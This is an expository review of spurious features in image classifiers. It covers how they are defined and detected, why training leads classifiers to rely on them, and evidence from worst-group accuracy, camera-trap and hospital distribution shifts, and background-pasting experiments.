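# Spurious Features in Image Classifiers and the Methods for Detecting Them

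## What a spurious feature is, and what must be shown to prove reliance on one

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "fox" or "badger". Ecologists use classifiers to sort pictures from motion-triggered cameras, and medical researchers have built them to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. A spurious feature is something that tends to appear with a class in the training images but is not part of what the class means. Examples are the snow behind a fox and the metal token that an X-ray technician places on a patient. A classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on such a feature, then fail on a fox in a meadow or a patient from another hospital. Researchers cannot detect this problem from the accuracy figure alone, so they have had to devise other methods.

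### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for its red, green and blue brightness. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns these into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers do this with a neural network, a stack of layers in which each unit typically computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and passes the result through a simple fixed function. A network often has millions of weights. In training, labelled photographs are run through the network and the weights are repeatedly adjusted by small amounts to bring the scores closer to the labels, without anyone entering a description of a class such as "fox".

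Units in the late layers respond to fairly large visual patterns. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, worked with the last layer before the scores in a widely used network, ResNet-50, where there are 2,048 such units. They used a version trained to withstand small deliberate distortions of the image, because in such networks the units often correspond to things people can recognise, such as fingers or wires. The step from these units to the class scores is plain addition. In the notation of Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, slightly simplified, the score of class *k* for an image *x* is

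$$f_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)+b_k$$

where φ<sub>j</sub>(x) is the output of late unit *j*, w<sub>kj</sub> is the weight of that unit for the class, and b<sub>k</sub> is a constant. Suppose one unit responds to snow and has a large positive weight for "fox". Snow then raises the fox score, and nothing in the formula marks that unit off from another that responds to pointed ears.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the image gives, for each input number, the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Many saliency maps, the pictures that mark which pixels matter to a classifier's output, start from the gradient. However, it only describes tiny changes. If a picture contains far more snow than is needed for a high fox score, darkening one white pixel may barely change the score, while replacing the whole snowfield with grass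 could change the output from "fox" to "badger".

### Core and spurious features

Singla and Feizi call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it. In their example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". For a fox, the coat and the shape of the head are core features, and snow is spurious.

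Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) builds this into its definition, in which a task's relevant features are those that solve it in the intended way, and any correlation between another feature and the target is spurious. Its example is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If the developer wants it to classify by the bird, the background is spurious. If the developer wants it to classify the same images by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious.

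A classifier used in a wildlife camera survey should not rely on habitat, even though habitat is real evidence about a species and a naturalist would sensibly use it to identify an animal in a blurred photograph. The survey usually exists to find out which animals are where. If the classifier outputs "fox" because there is snow, the survey records only the habitat, and an ecologist who wants to know whether foxes have moved onto grassland will get the answer "no" whether or not they have.

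Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, so even a representative sample of waterbird pictures will include a lot of water. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection, and more careful collection can remove it.

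Definitions differ on how strong a spurious correlation can be. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the class label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and they seem to be right. If every fox in a collection stood on snow, snow would predict "fox" without error in that collection, even though snow is not part of a fox.

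Researchers rarely use a formal definition to decide whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded the reasons given for treating a correlation as bad. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it did social or ethical harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. (A paper could count more than once.) Only 12 used a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on who is judging it. This is true of the label "spurious", but whether a given classifier's output changes when snow is replaced with grass does not depend on anyone's intentions.

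### Foxes on snow, badgers on grass

A constructed example shows why accuracy is a poor guide. Two rules classify 1,000 photographs of foxes and 1,000 of badgers. The snow rule outputs "fox" for snow and "badger" for grass. The coat rule uses the animal's coat and is right 95% of the time whatever the background.

| Group | Photographs | Snow rule correct | Coat rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes on snow | 950 | 100% | 95% |
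| Foxes on grass | 50 | 0% | 95% |
| Badgers on snow | 50 | 0% | 95% |
| Badgers on grass | 950 | 100% | 95% |
| All 2,000 | 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

The two rules score the same. Testing on photographs set aside at random before training, the usual precaution, would not separate them either, because a random share of this collection has about the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a classifier will do elsewhere.

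In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a very small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned their position and not their shape. They call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

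A distribution shift, a difference between the photographs a classifier was trained on and those it meets in use, exposes such a rule. The snow rule's accuracy equals the share of photographs in which the background is the usual one for the species, which is 95% in the original collection. If the four groups are equal in size, its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance. At a site with only foxes on grass and badgers on snow, it is 0%. The coat rule is 95% accurate in all three cases.

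Worst-group accuracy measures this in one number. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms a group for every combination of class and spurious feature, computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. This is 0% for the snow rule and 95% for the coat rule. Average accuracy doesn't show the difference because the two unusual groups together make up only 5% of the photographs, so getting all of them wrong lowers the average by only five points.

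Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird type and background. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% for every combination, so the gap could be detected only on images outside the training set.

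The measure works only if somebody already suspects the background and labels it in every test photograph. The groups that matter are also small. If a fifth of the fox and badger collection went into a test set, it would hold about ten foxes on grass, and a single mistake would change that group's accuracy by ten points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided small groups by balancing the backgrounds in their test set, which they could do because they made the pictures themselves.

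### Correlated, relied on, harmful

Discussions of spurious features often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the feature correlates with the class in the data. The second is that a particular classifier relies on the feature, meaning its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the image stays the same. The third is that this reliance does harm where people use the classifier. Snow can correlate with foxes in the data even if the classifier doesn't rely on it, and a classifier can rely on snow without doing harm.

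The correlation between a feature and a label can be measured by counting images, without a classifier. In the fox and badger collection, 95% of the snowy pictures show foxes, compared with 50% of all pictures, and the correlation coefficient between "snow" and "fox" is 0.9. A classifier could therefore use snow to help identify foxes, but the correlation doesn't prove that any classifier does, because one trained on the same collection could learn the coat rule instead.

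Proving that a classifier relies on a spurious feature requires evidence from the classifier itself, and the most direct kind is an intervention. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst traced the horse's answers to small involuntary movements of the people questioning it. He varied the conditions and found that the horse stopped answering correctly when it wore blinders or when the questioner did not know the answer.

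Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name and much the same reasoning to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a standard collection had a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, in a lower corner, and nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers with excellent test accuracy, a neural network and one that used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising the local patterns in an image. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly changed the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

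This is close to the strongest proof of reliance possible, because the edit changed only one thing and worked in both directions. The comparison also clearly distinguishes correlation from reliance, since both classifiers had learned from photographs with the same tags but only one depended on them.

Low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a classifier relies on the background. Foxes photographed on grass may differ from foxes photographed on snow in their coats, in the light, or in how much of the body the vegetation hides, and any of these differences could lower the accuracy of a classifier that ignores snow. Sagawa and colleagues largely avoided this problem by pasting birds onto backgrounds chosen separately. With ordinary photographs, an accuracy gap between groups is a reason to suspect reliance on the background, but confirming it requires a test in which only the background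 changes.

Such tests are possible because a classifier can be rerun at will. Bell and Wang point out that training data are a fixed snapshot, in which researchers cannot intervene to learn what causes what. However, anyone with access to the classifier can run an altered picture through it and compare the scores. A source tag is easy to remove, but it is much harder to replace the snow around a fox without changing the fox or leaving an artificial trace that itself shifts the score. Makers of counterfactual images, which are versions of a photograph altered in one respect, have to solve this problem.

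Reliance also comes in degrees. Removing the snow may lower the fox score slightly, or it may change the predicted class. Neuhaus and colleagues look for a more extreme case, in which the spurious feature alone, with no animal present, is enough to produce the class. They found that four different classifiers labeled photographs of bird feeders without any birds as "hummingbird". They call such features "harmful" and reserve "spurious" for features that a classifier has already picked up. Under the definitions used here, their "harmful" describes strong reliance and their "spurious" describes ordinary reliance. Whether the reliance does any harm is a separate question, and they note that a feature of this sort need not hurt test performance.

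To show that relying on a spurious feature does harm, one needs correctly labelled images from the place of use and some idea of how serious the mistakes are. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by its metal token, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its prediction. It did reasonably well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. A hospital planning to buy the program would want to know how it performed at new hospitals and which patients it misclassified.

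Whether this reliance does harm depends on what the classifier is used for. On the original 2,000 photographs, the snow rule gives the correct total of 1,000 foxes, because it misses 50 foxes on grass and mistakes 50 badgers on snow for foxes. That is good enough for a warden who needs only the total, but it would mislead an ecologist mapping where the foxes live, because the rule finds no foxes on grass.

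## Why training leads to reliance on spurious features

Training reduces a network's error on labelled photographs, and if most foxes in those photographs stand on snow, using snow as a cue can reduce that error. It is less obvious why a classifier would keep relying on snow when some of the foxes stand on grass and the coat identifies every animal.

### How labels come to match places, cameras and file formats

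A motion-triggered camera usually stays on the same tree for weeks, so its pictures share one background. If the tree stands next to a badger sett, most of the pictures show badgers, and the background becomes a predictor of "badger". Similarly, Delzer and Bender mention medical networks that classified samples as cancerous based on the staining patterns of a particular scanner or laboratory, which happened to be correlated with malignancy.

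Photographers' habits also tie labels to features, including some that people can't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, sorted the captions of about 40 million web images into 6,238 topics and compared these with the camera settings stored in the image files. Pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds differed from pictures of kitchens in exposure time. File compression varies with subject too. The association between an image's class and its JPEG settings was weak in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), and in a larger version of it (0.067).

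Networks pick up traces of how an image was processed or taken. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict these traces from those numbers. It was most accurate with encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, and with some of these it identified the level of JPEG compression more than 80% of the time. To test whether it could also identify the camera's manufacturer, they blanked out the central 95% of each photograph so that the subject could not reveal the answer. Accuracy was above 20% with every caption-trained encoder and above 30% with a few, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. These results show that the encoders' output contains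 this information, but not that a classifier built on an encoder would rely on it.

Rare classes create spurious correlations by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all images regardless of class. The probability that it takes the same value in all *n* images of a rare class is 2<sup>1−n</sup>. For ten images that is 1 in 512, so among 10,000 unrelated features, about 20 would each have the same value in all ten. Adding images of the common class helps to expose these coincidences, but only up to a point. Hackstein and Bender trained classifiers on medical images in which one hospital supplied 90% of a 100-image minority class and 10% of the majority class. Average accuracy over the combinations of class and hospital was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose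 as the researchers added majority images, then dropped when the majority was 30 times as large.

### A classifier with two weights

A case small enough to work by hand shows what training does with such a correlation. Let the label *y* be +1 for a fox and −1 for a badger. The core feature x<sub>c</sub>, the coat, always equals *y*. The spurious feature x<sub>s</sub>, the background, equals 3*y* in 95% of images and −3*y* in the other 5%, the exceptions. The classifier computes the score w<sub>c</sub>x<sub>c</sub> + w<sub>s</sub>x<sub>s</sub> and outputs "fox" if it is positive. Training lowers the average of the logistic loss,

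$$\ell=\ln\left(1+e^{-y(w_c x_c+w_s x_s)}\right)$$

which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to how fast the average loss falls as that weight rises. When both weights are zero, the loss on each image falls at a rate of 0.5 × *y* × the feature's value. The average rate is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the core weight and 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35 for the spurious weight. One step of size 1 therefore gives w<sub>c</sub> = 0.5 and w<sub>s</sub> = 1.35. A fox on snow then scores 0.5 + 4.05 = 4.55, but a fox on grass scores 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, so the classifier labels it a badger. The classifier gets every exception wrong, even though the coat matches the label in every image and the background matches it in only 95% of them.

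The size of the feature matters here as much as the correlation. If the background had size 1, like the coat, the model would classify the exceptions correctly after the first step, but only by a small margin. At 95% agreement, any background size above about 1.05 makes the model misclassify them.

With further training, the spurious weight starts to fall, because the loss on the usual images is now nearly flat and the exceptions largely determine the next steps. After 23 steps of size 1, the classifier gets every exception right.

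The maximum-margin solution shows where training is heading. It is the smallest pair of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here the conditions are

$$w_c+3w_s\ge 1,\qquad w_c-3w_s\ge 1$$

Adding them gives w<sub>c</sub> ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w<sub>c</sub> = 1 and w<sub>s</sub> = 0, which gives the background no weight. A single exception would have the same effect as 5%. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) use a version of this example in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to pose a puzzle. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature here, yet classifiers trained on real images often rely on such features even when the object's shape fully determines the label.

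Slow convergence explains part of this reliance. On data like these, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution only in the limit. The first steps give the background its weight, and later steps take very long to remove its influence because they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's contribution to the score, relative to the coat's, shrinks like 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the example, w<sub>s</sub> settles near 0.49 while w<sub>c</sub> keeps growing, and the background's contribution takes more than five million steps to fall to a tenth of the coat's. The classifier relies on the background all that time, by the definition used here, because its score changes with the background. It makes mistakes only if the background feature is larger at a new site than it was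 in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image and added a cue that matched the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. For a second training set, they repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Repeating images does not change the maximum-margin solution, yet networks trained on the second set lost more accuracy when the cue changed at test time.

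### Why the reliance lasts

The two-weight example is unrealistic because every coat is equally clear. Suppose that vegetation half hides some animals on their usual background, so that their core feature has size 0.2, while the exceptions all remain clear. The coat still identifies every animal, but a classifier that uses only the coat now needs w<sub>c</sub> = 5 to give the hidden animals a score of 1, and the sum of squares is 25. If the classifier also uses the background, w<sub>c</sub> = 1.67 and w<sub>s</sub> = 0.22 satisfy all the conditions, and the sum of squares is only 2.8. This is the new maximum-margin solution. It gives a half-hidden fox on grass a score of −0.33, so the classifier labels it a badger, and further training on the same images will not correct the error.

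Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew, and expect it to be common because the usual group is so much larger than the exceptions. In images of handwritten digits, they found that the weights needed to classify from core features alone grew with the number of images. They suspect that larger collections contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but they take the growth as an observation and don't explain it. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole collection, both using only core features. For a spurious feature of size 1 in a linear classifier, they prove that

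$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\;w_s\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

If *r* is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the score by at least 1.2. The score may have been only 1, so this is enough to change the class. If *r* is 1, the upper limit on that weight is zero, and the classifier does not rely on the background.

Counting how often visible features appear with each label can miss spurious features. In one experiment, researchers tinted most pictures in a collection of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no correlation between tint and species. When they tinted all the test pictures green, the accuracy of a ResNet fell by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking at the pictures.

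Reliance on spurious features also persists because core features are often noisy. If the coat gives the right answer in 90% of photographs and the snow in 95%, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate classifier for that collection follows the snow whenever the two disagree. Successful training can therefore produce this reliance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, which implies that using a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data.

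Large networks can also fit the exceptions to a rule one by one. A network is overparameterised if it has more than enough adjustable weights to classify every training image correctly. It can then memorise an image, meaning that it fits that image through accidental details and leaves its output for other images almost unchanged. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few images as possible. In the collection of 2,000 foxes and badgers, the snow rule gets 100 photographs wrong. If poor light makes the coat rule wrong for 200, a network that learns the snow rule has fewer photographs to memorise to reach zero training error. It then misclassifies new photographs of foxes on grass, because it has not memorised them.

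"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" tests the effect of classifier size on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted over land or water. Each picture was passed through a fixed, previously trained network, and a classifier was fitted to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the network's outputs. The pictures were weighted so that the four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, counted equally. With 90 combinations, the classifier could not fit all the training pictures, and its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group it classified least well) was 73.4% on test pictures. Among classifiers large enough to fit every training picture, the best worst-group accuracy was 57.6%, although their average accuracy was higher. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women, worst-group accuracy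 fell from 74.4% for the smallest network to below 40% for large ones.

Experiments on real photographs can't prove that memorisation is the cause, since blond men may differ from the other people in these portraits in more than one way. Sagawa and colleagues therefore simulated 3,000 examples in which the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. Increasing model size caused the same harm in this simulation. The harm stopped when they either made the spurious features uninformative or made the groups equal in size.

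Their account also explains why giving the rare groups more weight in the loss did so little for large networks. In the linear case, once a classifier can fit every training image, the solution depends on which images are in the collection, not on their weights, so discarding images changes it. Sagawa and colleagues discarded CelebA portraits until the four groups were equal in size, which left 3.4% of the collection. A large network trained on the remainder reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small network, trained on all the portraits, reached 74.4% and 88.7%.

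### Simplicity bias

Nagarajan and colleagues show that reliance on a spurious feature can last even if the core feature is perfectly informative and just as easy to learn. Many spurious features are probably easier to learn, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple classifiers, and they measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using one feature alone. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

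One experiment used images made by stacking two small pictures. In the first class, a handwritten zero stood above a car, and in the second, a handwritten one stood above a truck. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 of these images all reached 100% accuracy. Their accuracy barely changed when the vehicles were shuffled among the images so that they no longer matched the class, but it fell sharply when the digits were shuffled. The networks relied on the digits alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the vehicles.

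The digits may have been the better cue, but networks can also rely on a simple feature when it is the worse cue. Shah and colleagues showed this with synthetic data in which a simple feature could give the right answer 95% of the time and several complex features could give it every time. Networks trained on all the features ignored the complex ones and stopped at about 95% accuracy. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. A wide search over training settings didn't help, though Shah and colleagues note that other settings might.

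The idea that simplicity bias also explains why a classifier relies on snow to recognize foxes is a conjecture, and is presented as one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. When an image is made by stacking a digit and a vehicle, the digit has its own block of pixels, so an experimenter can shuffle it without changing the vehicle. In a photograph, the snow and the fox are harder to separate because the snow lights the fox's belly and hides its feet. Nobody can count the straight pieces a decision boundary would need for "coat" until someone defines the coat as a function of the pixels.

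### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that ignores the coat may lack any internal feature that responds to it, or it may have one and give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these possibilities by retraining only the last layer of a trained network. Delzer and Bender describe using group labels to assemble a small set in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the class, then training the final linear layer on that set. In the formula for the class score, the outputs φ<sub>j</sub> stay the same and only the weights w<sub>kj</sub> change. If this makes the classifier robust, the network must already have had units that respond to the core features.

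The two-weight example shows why a balanced set works. If half the images are exceptions, the spurious weight's initial growth rate is 0.5 × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and that rate stays at zero in every later step while the core weight grows.

The success of last-layer retraining fits poorly with the most extreme form of simplicity bias. For a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues prove that the weights on the complex feature barely change from their starting values, which would leave a retrained last layer little information about that feature to use. Their experiments on stacked pictures don't settle whether the inner layers learned the complex feature, because they measured only the networks' output. On photographs, the retraining result suggests that networks learn more features than they use. However, retraining can't reveal an unknown spurious feature, because someone must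 already know the feature to balance the retraining set.

### Camera traces in large pretrained models

Work on camera and compression traces tests these ideas at a larger scale. Ramos and colleagues could not say where the traces in existing encoders came from, partly because much of the training data is private, so Stojnić and colleagues trained their own networks. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's combination and the rest with a random one. As the share grew, a ResNet-50 became more accurate on test images compressed by the same scheme. Weak correlations between class and compression settings did not noticeably change accuracy on the original test images, but strong ones lowered it. Resizing and camera manufacturer also became easier to predict from the network's internal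 features, although neither was part of the experiment.

This is good evidence that correlation in the data causes the sensitivity, but the correlations that clearly did harm were far stronger than the 0.047 in ImageNet. Captioned web images have a stronger association between topic and camera settings, at 0.255. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million such images, with associations of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166, and trained networks on each to match images with captions. The strongest association consistently led to the most interference from camera settings, and the weakest tended to lead to the least. Selecting the images this way also changed the mix of topics, which could account for some of the difference.

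In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about compression was easy to recover from the middle layers but harder from the later ones. When compression correlated strongly with class, it kept getting easier to recover through to the last layer. Even when every class had its own JPEG settings, a single linear layer added afterwards improved the separation between classes, so the network had kept some information about what the pictures showed.

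The most direct evidence that existing encoders rely on spurious features comes from 730 pairs of photographs that Ramos and colleagues took. Each pair shows the same scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among photographs of other scenes. One encoder almost always succeeded when those other photographs came from a different type of camera than the given one, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. Caption-trained encoders were the most affected. Those trained without labels or captions were less affected, possibly because their training includes heavy random changes to colour, sharpness and framing. Stojnić and colleagues found support for this explanation when they added blur, colour changes and conversion to grey to the training of a ResNet-50. This greatly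 reduced its sensitivity, and its accuracy on a test set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

These searches were designed to be hard. When Ramos and colleagues assigned compression settings to the training images at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform settings. The large effects appeared when the settings were correlated with the class, which can also happen in practice if one hospital or camera site supplies most of the images of a class.

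## Accuracy at new places: camera traps and hospitals

A classifier that relies on the trees around a badger sett should be less accurate on photographs of badgers taken elsewhere. Researchers can check this by collecting labelled photographs from a new place and counting the mistakes, without examining the network's internals. The result is also useful to ecologists, who often train a classifier on photographs from existing cameras and then use it on photographs from new ones. But a new place differs in more than its background, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes.

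### Splitting photographs by camera

Many camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras ecologists use, take a burst of photographs about one second apart each time they are set off, so the photographs in a burst look almost the same. If researchers randomly put a fifth of all photographs in the test set and the rest in the training set, then for a test photograph from a burst of five, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup>) that at least one of the other four is in the training set. A network could then classify the test photograph correctly by matching it to a near copy.

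Even when researchers keep each burst together, training and test photographs from the same camera can show the same trees and rocks. To measure how well a classifier works at new places, researchers therefore use some cameras only for testing. They also need test photographs taken by the training cameras at other times, so that they can compare accuracy at new and familiar places.

### Terra Incognita

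Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used this design in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, with 57,868 photographs from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest and 15 animal classes such as "coyote" and "bird". They randomly chose nine cameras for testing and one for deciding when to stop training. The other ten supplied training photographs from even-numbered days and a second test set from odd-numbered days. They alternated days so that both sets covered the same seasons. Splitting at a single date had made the test harder, because the vegetation and the mix of animals changed over the year.

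A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on camera-trap photographs misclassified 19% of photographs from the training cameras and 41% of those from new cameras. A second network learned from crops, which contained only the rectangle around each animal.

| Input to the network | Error at training cameras | Error at new cameras | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
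| Crops | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Crops, counting a burst as correct if any frame is | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 2.2 |

More photographs from the same ten cameras improved accuracy at new cameras only slightly. It was 80.6% with a quarter of the training crops, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. In a separate analysis, a class needed about 500 training examples to reach a given error rate at the training cameras and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones.

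The design limits some rival explanations, because all 20 cameras stood in one region with the same species and plants, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. But the cameras still differed in other ways, such as whether they used infrared light or a white flash at night. *WILDS* (2020), which describes a later collection of tests for distribution shift, lists illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of animals among the differences between camera traps. *WildIng* (2026) adds motion blur, animals half out of the frame and animals so close to the lens that their proportions look wrong. If such photographs were more common at the nine test cameras, accuracy there would be lower even for a classifier that ignored the background.

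Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around any animal without naming its species. They scored them by mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed animals and wrong boxes. One detector scored 77.1 at the training cameras and 70.2 at new ones, or 84.8 and 84.1 when they used only its most confident detection from each burst. Darkness and blur make an animal harder to find as well as harder to name, so if they were the main cause of the classifiers' lower accuracy at new cameras, the detector's score should have fallen more than it did. This is decent evidence that image quality was not the whole problem, though not proof, because telling a bobcat from a house cat takes more detail than noticing that something is there.

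### What cropping shows

At the training cameras, cropping out most of the background reduced the error from 19% to 8%. Any cue from the background was useful at those cameras, so removing it should have left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. This is evidence against reading the improvement from cropping as a measure of how much the background had misled the network.

The likely reason is that cropping also enlarges the animal. The network's input was 299 pixels wide, so an animal spanning a tenth of a photograph's width would cover about 30 pixels before cropping and nearly all 299 after. Some of the improvement at new cameras must have the same cause, but how much can't be determined from the error rates alone. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points but slightly increased it as a ratio.

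The gap that remains after cropping must come from what is inside the rectangle, since the network never received the trees and rocks outside it. The cause could be the strip of ground and leaves around the animal, the light on it, poses that the training photographs lacked, or something else about its appearance. In one failure that Beery and colleagues show, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon.

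Cropping is useful in practice, whatever the explanation. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled images from the new region. They attribute the worst losses of accuracy in new regions to unseen species as well as new backgrounds. A classifier trained without a hyena class will mislabel every hyena, whatever the background.

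### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

A cleaner experiment changes only the background. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) did this to the training data for iWildCam, the camera-trap task in WILDS. Its training photographs come from 243 cameras in several parts of the world, including Kenyan savanna and Guatemalan forest. Gao and colleagues cut out the animals, pasted them onto backgrounds from other training cameras, and trained on the resulting images. One version allowed any of these backgrounds, and another used only those from cameras that had also recorded the same species.

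The usual score for iWildCam is macro F1. For elephants, precision is the share of the classifier's "elephant" labels that are right, and recall is the share of elephant photographs that it labels "elephant". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with ten thousand.

| Training photographs | Macro F1 at training cameras | Macro F1 at new cameras |
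|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Animals pasted onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Animals pasted onto backgrounds from cameras that recorded the species | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Pasting animals onto any background raised the score by 4.5 points at new cameras but by only 0.6 at the training cameras. We would expect this pattern if the first network had learned to associate particular backgrounds with particular species. A general benefit from more varied training images would probably have appeared at both sets of cameras. Gao and colleagues make a similar check. Across many networks, the score at training cameras predicts the score at new ones fairly well, and ordinary alterations such as distorting the colours improve both along the same line. The version with matched backgrounds scored higher at new cameras than that line predicts. The cut edges of the pasted animals cannot explain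 the gain either, because the test photographs had none.

The experiment does not identify what in the backgrounds misled the network, or settle which parts of a background are spurious. Gao and colleagues treat the details of one camera's view, such as whether it contains two trees or three, as spurious. They treat habitat as a legitimate cue, because an African elephant is very unlikely to turn up in Guatemala and many of the animals are blurred or half hidden. Keeping the habitat roughly intact raised the score at new cameras by another 1.8 points. In a survey of where species live, however, relying on habitat is a defect, even if it raises macro F1.

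Gao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why more photographs from the same cameras help so little. They analyse a linear regression model that has unlimited photographs from each of *D* training cameras, where *p* numbers describe a background. Let *C* be the extra error at new cameras, compared with the best possible linear model, of a model that ignores backgrounds completely. If *D* is smaller than *p*, training on unaltered photographs gives an expected extra error of at least

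$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

With 243 cameras and 1,000 background features, that is 76% of *C*. The number of photographs per camera does not appear in the formula. With few cameras, each habitat appears with only a few arrangements of trees and rocks, and more photographs of those arrangements cannot separate the habitat from the arrangements. Randomising these details while keeping the habitat reduces the number of features the model has to learn about, and the extra error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *D*)/*D* once there are enough cameras.

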